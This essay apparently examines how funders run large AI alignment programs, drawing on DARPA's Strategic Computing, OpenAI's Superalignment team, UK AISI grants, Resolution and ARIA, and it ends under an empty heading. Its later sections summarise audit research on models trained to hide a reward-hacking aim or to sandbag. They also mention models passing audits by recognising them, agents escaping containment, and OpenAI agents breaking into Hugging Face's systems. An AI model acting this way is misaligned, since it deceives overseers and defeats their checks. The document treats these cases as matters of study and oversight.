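DARPA's 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Roland and Shiman (2002), in the main history of the program, also titled *Strategic Computing*, show that the two men most responsible for the plan disagreed about how to develop this technology. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve chips, computers and software together and see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought that Congress would pay only for products it could picture, and that working toward such products would advance the research. The plan therefore promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and software to help naval commanders.

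DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta in August 1984 to build the vehicle, for $10.6 million. The university researchers who were supposed to supply its vision software got their contracts after that, some of them a year later. DARPA then scheduled an extra demonstration for six months before the first planned one, so Martin Marietta's engineers mostly used parts they could buy. In May 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road in under 18 minutes. The rules let it drive without using its camera for up to a quarter of the distance.

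Each success led to a harder demonstration, and the engineers could not risk failing in front of Congress and the press. Roland and Shiman call this "the tyranny of the demonstration". Shadows, reflections and mud on the asphalt confused the vision system. To save time, the engineers used software that assumed the road was flat. A subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot. The vehicle was supposed to be a shared test bed for outside researchers, but in the two months before one demonstration it made more than 400 practice runs, which left little time for anyone else's experiments.

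Carnegie Mellon University responded by building its own vehicle, Navlab, from a Chevrolet van. It first ran at ten centimetres a second, and the researchers could try risky ideas because few people were watching. DARPA's desert races later allowed teams to fail in public too, because many entered and the program's reputation didn't depend on any one of them.

In a November 1987 test, Martin Marietta's vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour, four more than required, and steered around plastic trash cans. The next day a panel of officials and researchers arrived to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a show. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle the following April. The Army had never asked for it, and one officer pointed out that such a huge, slow, white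 vehicle would be an easy target. The vehicle had passed its tests, but they didn't measure what the researchers wanted to learn or what soldiers needed.

The Navy's software fared better. DARPA installed a test version beside the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii and fed it the same data the staff received. Officers tried it and told the developers what to change. By 1987 one program, which tracked the readiness of ships, did in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours. The officers could judge the result themselves because they already did the job by hand.

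### How support for machine intelligence fell away

Lack of money was part of Strategic Computing's trouble. Cuts to reduce the federal deficit hit the program hard in 1986 and 1987, partly because President Reagan protected his missile defence program from them. DARPA's new leaders also favoured other projects, including a proposed aerospace plane that cost the agency about as much in 1987 as all of Strategic Computing.

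The research had also disappointed the people in charge. They had counted on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and hoped to build general versions that would work in many fields. Developers made useful systems for particular tasks but never got the general ones to work. The program changed managers repeatedly, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to give it a coherent management scheme.

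Computers, meanwhile, kept getting faster, and Stephen Squires, who ran the program's work on computer design, increasingly aimed at a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second by 1996. Unlike machine intelligence, this was a clear target, and it fitted a new government initiative in high-performance computing. DARPA shifted its attention to that initiative and let Strategic Computing end on 30 June 1993 without any public accounting. That May, congressional auditors had criticised the agency for overemphasising hardware while the software for its parallel machines remained primitive.

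### When a number replaces the goal

People in all three programs came to rely on something they could count, but for different reasons and with different degrees of openness. Cancer officials kept the goal of reducing deaths but publicized a more flattering figure. The leaders of the Human Brain Project narrowed their goals after outside scientists publicly told them to. DARPA changed its goal from machine intelligence to speed and never announced that it had given up on intelligence.

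Narrowing a goal can be honest. The brain project's mediators were right to ask for achievable objectives, and its patients with epilepsy may benefit more from a modest model than from an ambitious one. But narrowing a goal does harm when the funder meets the narrow goal and takes credit for the broad one. Roland and Shiman argue that Congress should require a review after any program on this scale. A funder could make that review much easier by recording the original aim, explaining every later change, and paying outsiders to judge the program against both the original and revised aims.

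An alignment program would need this protection more than these programs did, because their failures were easy to see. People kept dying of cancer, no simulated brain existed, and nobody took avoiding some trash cans as proof that a driverless vehicle was ready for battle. An alignment program might set out to make AI systems trustworthy and end up lowering the rate of bad behaviour on a fixed set of tests. If it met the second target, a developer could easily believe that it had met the first.

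### Whether the money was wasted

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed as a coordinated attempt to build machine intelligence but probably spent its money as effectively as any government research program. They also report a claim that one planning tool was valuable enough to American logistics in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the program had spent on AI. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, Gwern suggests that many of the program's goals were premature.

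A program can produce useful things and still be a poor use of money if something else would have produced more. Bowen makes this point in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, noting that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA spent huge sums on AI. The comparison is a little unfair, since Berners-Lee worked at a publicly funded laboratory and built on the internet, which DARPA had helped create. Still, it shows that government spending on a field is a poor guide to the results.

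Defenders of all three programs can argue that a program may miss its announced aim and still build a field. Money from the cancer act supported a network of initially 15 research centres. One of them, in Seattle, received $6.4 million in 1974 alone, according to Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016). The brain project left behind an atlas and a platform, with €38 million from the Commission for further development until 2026. Strategic Computing's vehicle research trained engineers who kept working on autonomous vehicles. William Whittaker, whose laboratory built Navlab, led the Carnegie Mellon team whose Hummer went furthest in DARPA's first desert race.

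This defence is persuasive, because nobody can plan a discovery like the oncogene, but it is also very hard to refute. Any program that spends a billion dollars will leave behind trained people, data and publications, so a defender needs to show that it left more than ordinary grants would have. Field-building can also go wrong. The brain project divided European neuroscientists and made some of them wary of joining. Strategic Computing discounted neural networks, which Carnegie Mellon later used to steer its vehicles and which now underlie nearly all advanced AI.

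A funder might also build a field without promising a breakthrough. When neuroscientists criticised the American BRAIN Initiative, announced in 2013, officials paused it and let 15 experts spend a year defining its goals. They chose better tools for recording and stimulating the brain, which researchers could test one by one. The initiative avoided a revolt like the one that nearly ended its European counterpart. It still benefited from looking like a moonshot. One of its organisers said that members of Congress always wanted to hear about a new idea.

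These three cases don't show how often vague programs fail. They are famous partly because they missed ambitious aims, and people may remember a vague program that succeeded as one that had a clear goal. Some of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the programs, such as the former directors who praised the cancer program. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but withdrew its support before they finished, and it never gave them full access to its records.

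### Building a field before a deadline

The benefits of field-building often arrive late. Scientists traced the chicken virus's cancer gene to a normal gene in 1976, but trastuzumab, one of the first drugs designed to block the product of a human oncogene, won American approval only in 1998. DARPA's desert race had its first finisher seventeen years after Martin Marietta's vehicle was cancelled. These delays were a drawback, but the discoveries were still useful because patients still needed cancer treatments and armies still wanted driverless vehicles.

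Alignment research may not have that much time. If developers build far more capable systems within a few years, a mature science of alignment ten years later could come too late to prevent irreversible harm. A funder can't defend a failed alignment program just by pointing to the researchers it trained. The funder would also have to argue that those researchers will produce something in time, or that governments and companies will wait for them.

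Some parts of a field can produce results early. The Navy had useful software within about three years, and the cancer centres were receiving money just as quickly. An alignment program could likewise produce shared testing environments, trained evaluators and collections of known failures long before anyone had a general solution. It could not speed up the discovery of a missing theory in the same way. If alignment needs an equivalent of Newton's laws, the best time to fund that work is well before the deadline, while researchers can still follow unexpected results and don't have to stage a demonstration every six months.

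## Large alignment funding: OpenAI's Superalignment team, the Alignment Project and Resolution

Funding for alignment research has grown quickly since 2023. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, the Alignment Project, a fund led by a British government institute, awarded more than £27 million, and a philanthropic organisation gave $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit. These funders had to choose recipients and set terms without a test for whether anyone had solved the problem.

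### Four years to align superintelligence

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The researchers planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert and run it on a huge scale. They would search its behaviour and inner workings for problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them.

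OpenAI's Superalignment team had a deadline, a large budget and one goal, which made it closer to a crash program than anything alignment researchers had tried before. OpenAI even gave a success criterion. It wrote in a footnote to its announcement that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety communities with evidence and arguments. This was sensible, since a solution that nobody trusts is of little use. But those communities disagree about what alignment means, and OpenAI could not use the criterion to tell after a year or two whether the team was making enough progress.

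The team did produce one result that other researchers could measure and repeat. In December 2023 it published an experiment on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weak model stood in for human supervisors. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a far less capable model, at the level of GPT-2, and encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it was confident that its supervisor was wrong. On language tasks, GPT-4 then typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. The method worked much less well for predicting which answers people would prefer. The researchers also warned that future models might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 had imitated GPT-2's.

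Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the promised 20 percent.

The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether a crash program for alignment could work, because the team did not get its planned four years or, apparently, the computing power it was promised. It is better evidence about the risk of relying on a funder's promise. Computing power is easy to measure, but only OpenAI could see how much the team received, and the company had not said whether it would provide the full share each year or spread it over four years. Pfizer had a contract for its vaccine doses, while the Superalignment team depended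 on executives who also needed the same chips for products.

OpenAI also offered money to outsiders. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million program with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could win a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

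Such quick decisions suited a company that thought superintelligence might arrive within ten years and saw "lots of low-hanging fruit". They also suited its aim of attracting newcomers, who had no record in the field for reviewers to study. Nobody appears to have published an overall assessment of what the grants achieved.

### 800 applications and 60 projects

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders. By the time it announced its first grants, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also receive computing power and advice from the institute's alignment team. The average award works out at roughly £450,000.

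UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose projects from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. They helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, less than 8 percent of all applications but more than half of the shortlist.

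The process is careful by the field's standards, but all five criteria concern what a project might do. Three of the funded projects show how differently a funder would have to judge the results.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach, but theirs should reach solutions according to a known probability distribution. They can measure whether it does, and whether a change to the model's design speeds up training. They also hope to steer training towards aligned solutions. To check whether this works, they will need a way to recognise an aligned solution.

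The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. For example, they are modelling how developers might shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. Other economists can check their mathematics, but whether the models describe real AI systems is a matter of judgement.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, hoping it will have no hidden aims. Testers could look for signs of such aims but would face the usual difficulty of proving that there are none.

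Bengio is also one of the expert advisers whom UK AISI lists as guiding the project's research focus. This is no evidence of favouritism, and such overlaps are hard to avoid when a field has few experienced researchers, but they give funders a reason to publish who judged which proposals. The biologist Norton Zinder's committee complained about a similar closeness between officials and contractors in the American cancer program.

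AI companies supplied part of the money. OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund, would pay for more of the projects reviewers had already vetted and would not affect the selection. It wanted independent researchers to explore ideas that its own staff might neglect, because "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable". That uncertainty is a good reason to start 60 projects at once, but the Manhattan Project's leaders also had measurements they could use to decide which approaches to stop.

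UK AISI has announced whom it funded but has not yet reported what the projects found, which is unsurprising so soon after the awards. The institute was optimistic because of the number and variety of applications, but these are evidence of researchers' interest in alignment, not of progress. It also said that applications for another round would open in the summer. It now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. By then, some of the people who had run the first round had left to start their own organisation.

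### Resolution's conditional money

Resolution, originally called Sequent, started in June 2026. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, who had been UK AISI's chief scientist, other members of the institute's alignment team, and researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

In their launch post, Resolution's founders complained that AI companies mostly react to faults as they appear. A company may have a method that works in its tests without knowing when it will fail. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in controlled situations will also behave well elsewhere. One such reason would be a proof that a training procedure, given enough time and data, reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. The founders hope to prove this under simplifying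 assumptions and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can, since they don't expect to prove it for real neural networks.

In a method called debate, two AI systems argue and a judge decides who is right. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, but the proof would be useless if ordinary training never led them to that strategy. Resolution therefore wants its specialists in debate to work beside specialists in how networks learn. It also plans to use AI agents heavily. Proofs and experiments would provide two different ways to catch the agents' mistakes, which is better than relying on whether reviewers find the work persuasive. But someone still has to choose the definitions and the theorems worth proving, and the founders admit that AI models are worse at this than the best human researchers. They describe their research as a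 portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail".

The money came from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of $108 million, including a small budget for funding other groups, and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Coefficient approved it six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder for now. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

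About a third of the money therefore depends on inputs. Coefficient can count the researchers Resolution hires and see how much computing they use, but it would struggle to judge how much closer they had come to aligning a superintelligence. The condition guards against the risk that a new organisation fails to attract enough good people and then leaves the money idle or spends it badly. It also avoids paying for a false success. If the $52 million had depended on producing a promising alignment method by a certain date, Resolution would have had a strong incentive to call some method promising even if it wasn't.

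A research group can meet such a condition while pursuing a dead end. It can also meet it by hiring people it would otherwise have rejected, or by running more experiments than it needs. Resolution's announcement does not define "hiring success", so the condition's value depends on how closely Coefficient examines the quality of the staff and their reasons for wanting more computing. The condition only controls the organisation's growth, so Coefficient will have to judge the research separately.

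Resolution's results may be tested when it looks for more money. Its founders said they would prepare to raise at least ten times their initial target of $100 million to $150 million if they could show that they were successfully pursuing many investigations in parallel. Funders should be wary of that measure, because a large number of completed investigations could mean very little. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied completed two investigations, and experts rejected both papers.

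Resolution also says it will have used the grant well if it finds evidence that alignment is hard. It stayed outside the AI companies partly because "we might need to yell" about such evidence. Strong evidence of an obstacle could be very valuable, because it would give companies and governments a reason to slow down. But if both progress and obstacles count as success, the grant can hardly fail by Resolution's own standard. Coefficient could make failure possible by agreeing with Resolution in advance on what kind of obstacle would change a developer's plans.

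### Founders for problems nobody owns

Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders to start organisations that take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, had described the same approach in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). His staff identify a gap, search for a founder, and help that person build a project to fill it. His examples included a scorecard for AI companies, technology for verifying international agreements, and more specialised auditors.

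This resembles the way a DARPA program manager works, and it suits problems that a funder can describe but that no applicant has offered to solve. Coefficient can easily tell whether a founder has produced a scorecard. It will take longer to learn whether the scorecard changes how companies behave, and it will be harder still to tell whether that change has made their systems safer. Coefficient had to close an open call for proposals to free up staff for this work, so people with ideas it had not thought of lost one way to apply.

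### From millions to billions

Governments have so far spent little on checking AI systems compared with the amounts now under discussion. IFP, an American think tank, puts the budget of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year. The New Lines Institute (2026) proposes that the federal government invest $1.5 billion over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, for uses where failures would be dangerous. It also wants working groups to develop measures for evaluating such systems and use those measures to guide the investment.

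In March 2026 RAND analysed a $10 billion national program of research on making AI trustworthy. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), RAND used break-even analysis to examine whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. This kind of analysis works out how much a program would have to achieve to be worth its cost, not how much it will achieve.

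A program that costs *C* and would help prevent a disaster costing *L* breaks even if it lowers the probability of that disaster by *C*/*L*. For example (with invented numbers, not RAND's), a $10 billion program breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the program needs to lower the probability by 1 percentage point.

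Losses this large make almost any program that might help look worthwhile, unless the analysis also counts the chance that alignment research produces a false success, which raises the risk. Suppose the $10 billion program has a 20 percent chance of finding a sound method, which would lower the probability of the $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It also has a 15 percent chance of producing an unsound method that developers trust, which would raise the probability by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 percentage points, worth $5 billion, or half the program's cost. Without the false successes, the program would be worth twice its cost. So a break-even analysis can justify a large budget only if the funder has some idea how often the research will mislead people.

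The advocacy group ARI argues that the federal government can supply research funding that philanthropists cannot. It points out that investment by the National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without displacing private money. This is a fair argument that public funding produces more research, but it is weaker for alignment, where more patents or papers don't necessarily make anyone safer.

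Private donors may soon have more money than governments have offered. Muehlhauser expected Coefficient to direct about $1 billion to AI in 2026 from Good Ventures, its main funder, though much of that goes to work other than alignment research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That figure covers giving to every cause, and Berger presented it as a model's output. Anthropic had gone public by late November.

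| Amount | What it pays for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | OpenAI's outside grants | Launched in 2023 |
| Over £27 million | First round of the Alignment Project | Awarded |
| $160 million | Resolution | $52 million of it conditional |
| About $1 billion a year | Coefficient's AI grants from Good Ventures | Expected for 2026 |
| $1.5 billion over five years | Research on safety-critical neuro-symbolic AI | Proposed to the US government |
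| $10 billion | A national program on trustworthy AI | Analysed by RAND |
| About $40 billion a year | New American philanthropy for all causes | Projected |

The new money could disappear quickly. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists questions that Austin Chen, a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, collected for a meeting on AI safety strategy in October, along with other people's comments. The first question is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several major donors' fortunes depend heavily on AI, so a crash could cut many grants at once.

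Another commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That may be true of urgent work on the next generation of models, but it is less true of slow theoretical research, which a stall would give people time to finish. A researcher who lost a salary in the crash could not simply resume two years later. Stan is concerned that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly relies on wealth those companies created. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

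### Money, people or judgement

Funders have changed their minds about what limits alignment grantmaking. *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now*, a 2023 post, says that grantmakers had more money than projects they liked for several years, and that this reversed within a month or two. Three years later, most funders say that money is plentiful again, but they disagree about what is scarce.

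Muehlhauser argues that a shortage of people who can choose grants limits spending. He estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, and that without that person the money would usually sit unused for another year. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people do this work worldwide and expects them soon to direct more than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, each would direct an average of $17 million to $33 million.

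Scott Alexander, a writer who sometimes helps the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, doubted this in the discussion under Muehlhauser's post. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The fund brings in temporary grantmakers who spend a month or two choosing grants and then give away millions. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

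Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may lack money for several reasons. It may want to avoid depending on Coefficient, or have only recently found a use for more money. Coefficient may also think its next million dollars would do more good elsewhere. He added that finding founders takes far more time than answering applications. This explains part of the gap, but he also said that some groups lacked money because they were waiting for staff to examine them. Brief, shared investigations could shorten that queue.

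Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, divided an estimated 1,400 people working on AI safety by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. Many of those people work at companies that don't need grants, so the load seemed light to him. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people could be working on AI safety if they had funding. That number is a better measure in principle, but nobody knows what it is.

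Researchers and founders may be scarce too. Resolution's founders say a shortage of experienced people for founding teams makes money harder to spend, and admit they may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. They also don't plan to hire early-career researchers who need much mentoring, so other organisations will have to train the next group. Peter Favaloro of Open Philanthropy earlier blamed his organisation's limited technical grantmaking on a lack of staff, but said they had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

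These shortages are connected. Operation Warp Speed's officials only had to choose plausible vaccines, because trials would later identify the ones that worked. Alignment funders have no such trial, so grantmakers must learn a great deal about a group before funding it and again before renewing the grant. More grantmakers would let Coefficient examine more groups, but they would still be relying on opinion rather than trial results.

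Funders could instead examine each grant less carefully. A crash program involves accepting waste, and Hazell thinks that AI safety funders have already lowered their standards somewhat over the past year. Less scrutiny makes sense for shared computing, training and the search for new failures, where a bad grant mostly wastes money. It is riskier when a group claims to have a solution, especially if AI companies might use the group's work to justify deploying a system.

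### Whether funding discourages ambition

Some researchers think funders are too cautious. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wishes the typical AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and blames job and funding incentives. He wants the field to honour people who took such risks even when their work didn't succeed.

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its ambitious program, but thought that trying to reverse-engineer neural networks had probably been bad for the field, because it occupied people who could have done something more useful. He thought the ambition itself made that research worse, and wished people had either become more pragmatic earlier or made more careful claims about their progress. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a turn to more pragmatic work, and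 Anthropic's team made a similar change in December 2026. These decisions partly support his view, though the tools these teams now use may build partly on the earlier work.

The largest recent grants do not fit Braun's complaint well. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, whose bets might all fail, and Project Tailwind explicitly asks for ambitious work. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a funder's search for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. But Resolution's founders already had strong reputations. A young researcher with a one-year grant may still be wise to choose a small problem, because an experiment that works is easier to show a funder at renewal time than an unfinished ambitious idea.

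Braun and Shlegeris also disagree about what an unsuccessful project was worth, and neither can point to a result that would settle it. When a vehicle failed in DARPA's desert race, its engineers could see what had stopped it, such as a rock. When an ambitious alignment project fails, researchers may not know whether the idea was wrong, the team was weak or the money ran out too soon.

### What funders have published about past grants

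Funders could improve these judgements by publishing which earlier grants succeeded, but they have published little that an outsider could check. Muehlhauser says Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and has learned from their results, partly through private information about the recipients. Hazell claims a strong record of starting valuable organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger draws on a decade of grantmaking to discuss how the value of early bets compounds. They may all be right, but Muehlhauser and Hazell were recruiting when they wrote, and an organisation can grow for years without making AI safer.

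Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 shows how hard such a review would be. One commenter under Muehlhauser's post thinks the grant looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asks Coefficient to reflect on it publicly. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board, so a defender could argue that it bought some influence over a company that would have grown anyway. To judge the grant fairly, Coefficient would need to know what OpenAI would have done without the money. It can't know that, but it could publish what it expected in 2017 and where it now thinks it was wrong.

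Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources into one database that people can search by funder and recipient. A later reviewer could use it to choose a fair sample of grants instead of looking only at the famous ones.

FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* goes further by predicting outcomes that anyone can check. In one question, Transluce, a non-profit that makes tools for examining AI systems, counts as a success if two separate organisations each publish an official evaluation after 1 August 2026 that names its tools. The forecasters lowered their estimate slightly because AI companies and government institutes rarely give public credit for such tools, although many already use Transluce's privately. The question has a clear answer, but a donor who relied on it would partly be measuring how willing companies are to credit outsiders.

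## What can stand in for a success criterion

Most alignment funders judge people and proposals because they have no final test for the results. They could get more evidence from auditing games, machine-checked proofs, independent judges inside AI companies, and payments that depend on how well a method holds up. An unsound method could get past any one of these, but often for different reasons, so combining them helps.

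### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. The organisers know what they planted, so they can score the auditors. Nobody can score auditors this way when they examine an ordinary model and report that it looks fine.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train a model using a reward model, a second system that scores answers roughly as a person would. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which the model in training can learn to exploit. The researchers invented 52 of these mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes and to avoid admitting that it was doing so. The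 model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams had three days to investigate a model, knowing nothing about its hidden aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret.

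This is a good argument for giving auditors deep access, but the way the researchers planted the flaw made it easier to find. The training data included documents describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. If a model developed a bad aim by accident, its training data would not include a description of that aim.

*AuditBench* (2026), a later game, uses an AI agent to audit 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agent did best with tools that only send prompts to the model, so access to the model's inner workings helped less than the 2025 game might suggest. It also found behaviours more easily when the researchers had planted them through documents than through examples of the behaviour, so an auditor's score depends partly on how the organisers plant the flaw.

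In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on a test of ability. A second team, the auditors, could not reliably tell which ones. Training the models on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had hidden anything. Including honest models made the game more realistic, because auditors of a real product don't know whether it has a flaw, so they can't simply keep looking until they find one and must decide when to stop.

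Nobody knows how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones, and the difference could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in five has a dangerous flaw, and that auditors find 90 percent of planted flaws and never raise a false alarm. If they find natural flaws just as often, a model that passes has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. If they find only 30 percent of natural flaws, the chance is about 15 percent, even though their record on planted flaws is the same.

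Developers could help measure this difference. A company that finds a natural flaw in an unreleased model could keep the flaw confidential for a few weeks and give auditors the unrepaired model, along with several that have no known flaw. Such cases would be rare and limited to flaws that someone had managed to find. A model that behaves well because it recognises an audit could pass either kind of game.

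### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians have a far better test in proof checkers such as Lean, which are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. An AI system can produce any number of wrong arguments, and the checker will reject them.

By August 2026 an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the main result in each had seen no progress for at least a decade. The model also translated its arguments into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. Machine-checked proofs for two of the Millennium problems followed within four months.

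Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing at its usual prices. Willison took the figure to be the cost of each solution, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. A wrong proof has practically no chance of passing a check by luck, so this omission doesn't weaken a checked proof, though it would make successes in most other fields less convincing.

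But a checker can only test the statement it is given. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, who sometimes stated them ambiguously. Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each one (Quanta Magazine, 2026). This takes skill even for a question about whole numbers, and nobody has done it for a sentence such as "this model will not deceive its users".

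### From a theorem to a working system

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to bring this kind of certainty to AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million program. Under the original plan, experts would write a mathematical description of whatever the AI was going to control, called a world model, and a specification of what the AI had to achieve or avoid. The AI would have to supply a proof that its output met the specification. ARIA also planned a common platform for writing the models and specifications and checking the proofs.

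One of ARIA's examples is balancing an electricity grid, where a proof might establish that a controller will never overload a power line if demand stays below a certain level and every circuit breaker opens within a tenth of a second. If a breaker sticks, the line may burn even though the theorem is still true. Engineers can reduce that risk by testing breakers. A similar proof for a general-purpose assistant would need a mathematical description of people and of the harm the assistant might do them, and nobody has either in a form that would support a useful theorem.

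Even ordinary software can fail after programmers have proved it correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three such systems and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about the interfaces between proved and unproved parts.

ARIA has since narrowed its program. In late 2025 it dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for writing the models and proofs, because it expected general-purpose models to do this soon. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems such as grids. ARIA had thought developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, and it had hoped to show industry a safer way to use powerful AI than an open chat service. By the time it cancelled the round, developers had made such models openly available.

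In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recalls that the program originally aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical industries. Since May 2026 it has concentrated on cybersecurity and on an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write proofs. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. A recent funding call also invited teams to attack such systems, which is a good way to find the kind of false assumption that Fonseca and colleagues described.

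ARIA has moved towards problems for which people can write a specification, and it has publicly explained why, which DARPA never did when it gave up on machine intelligence. The containment work could help alignment researchers, because a proof that an agent can't escape through a particular piece of software makes the agent safer to study. But the agent might still sabotage its assigned work or persuade someone to let it out, so the proof wouldn't justify a developer in calling the whole system "provably safe".

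### Judges inside the companies

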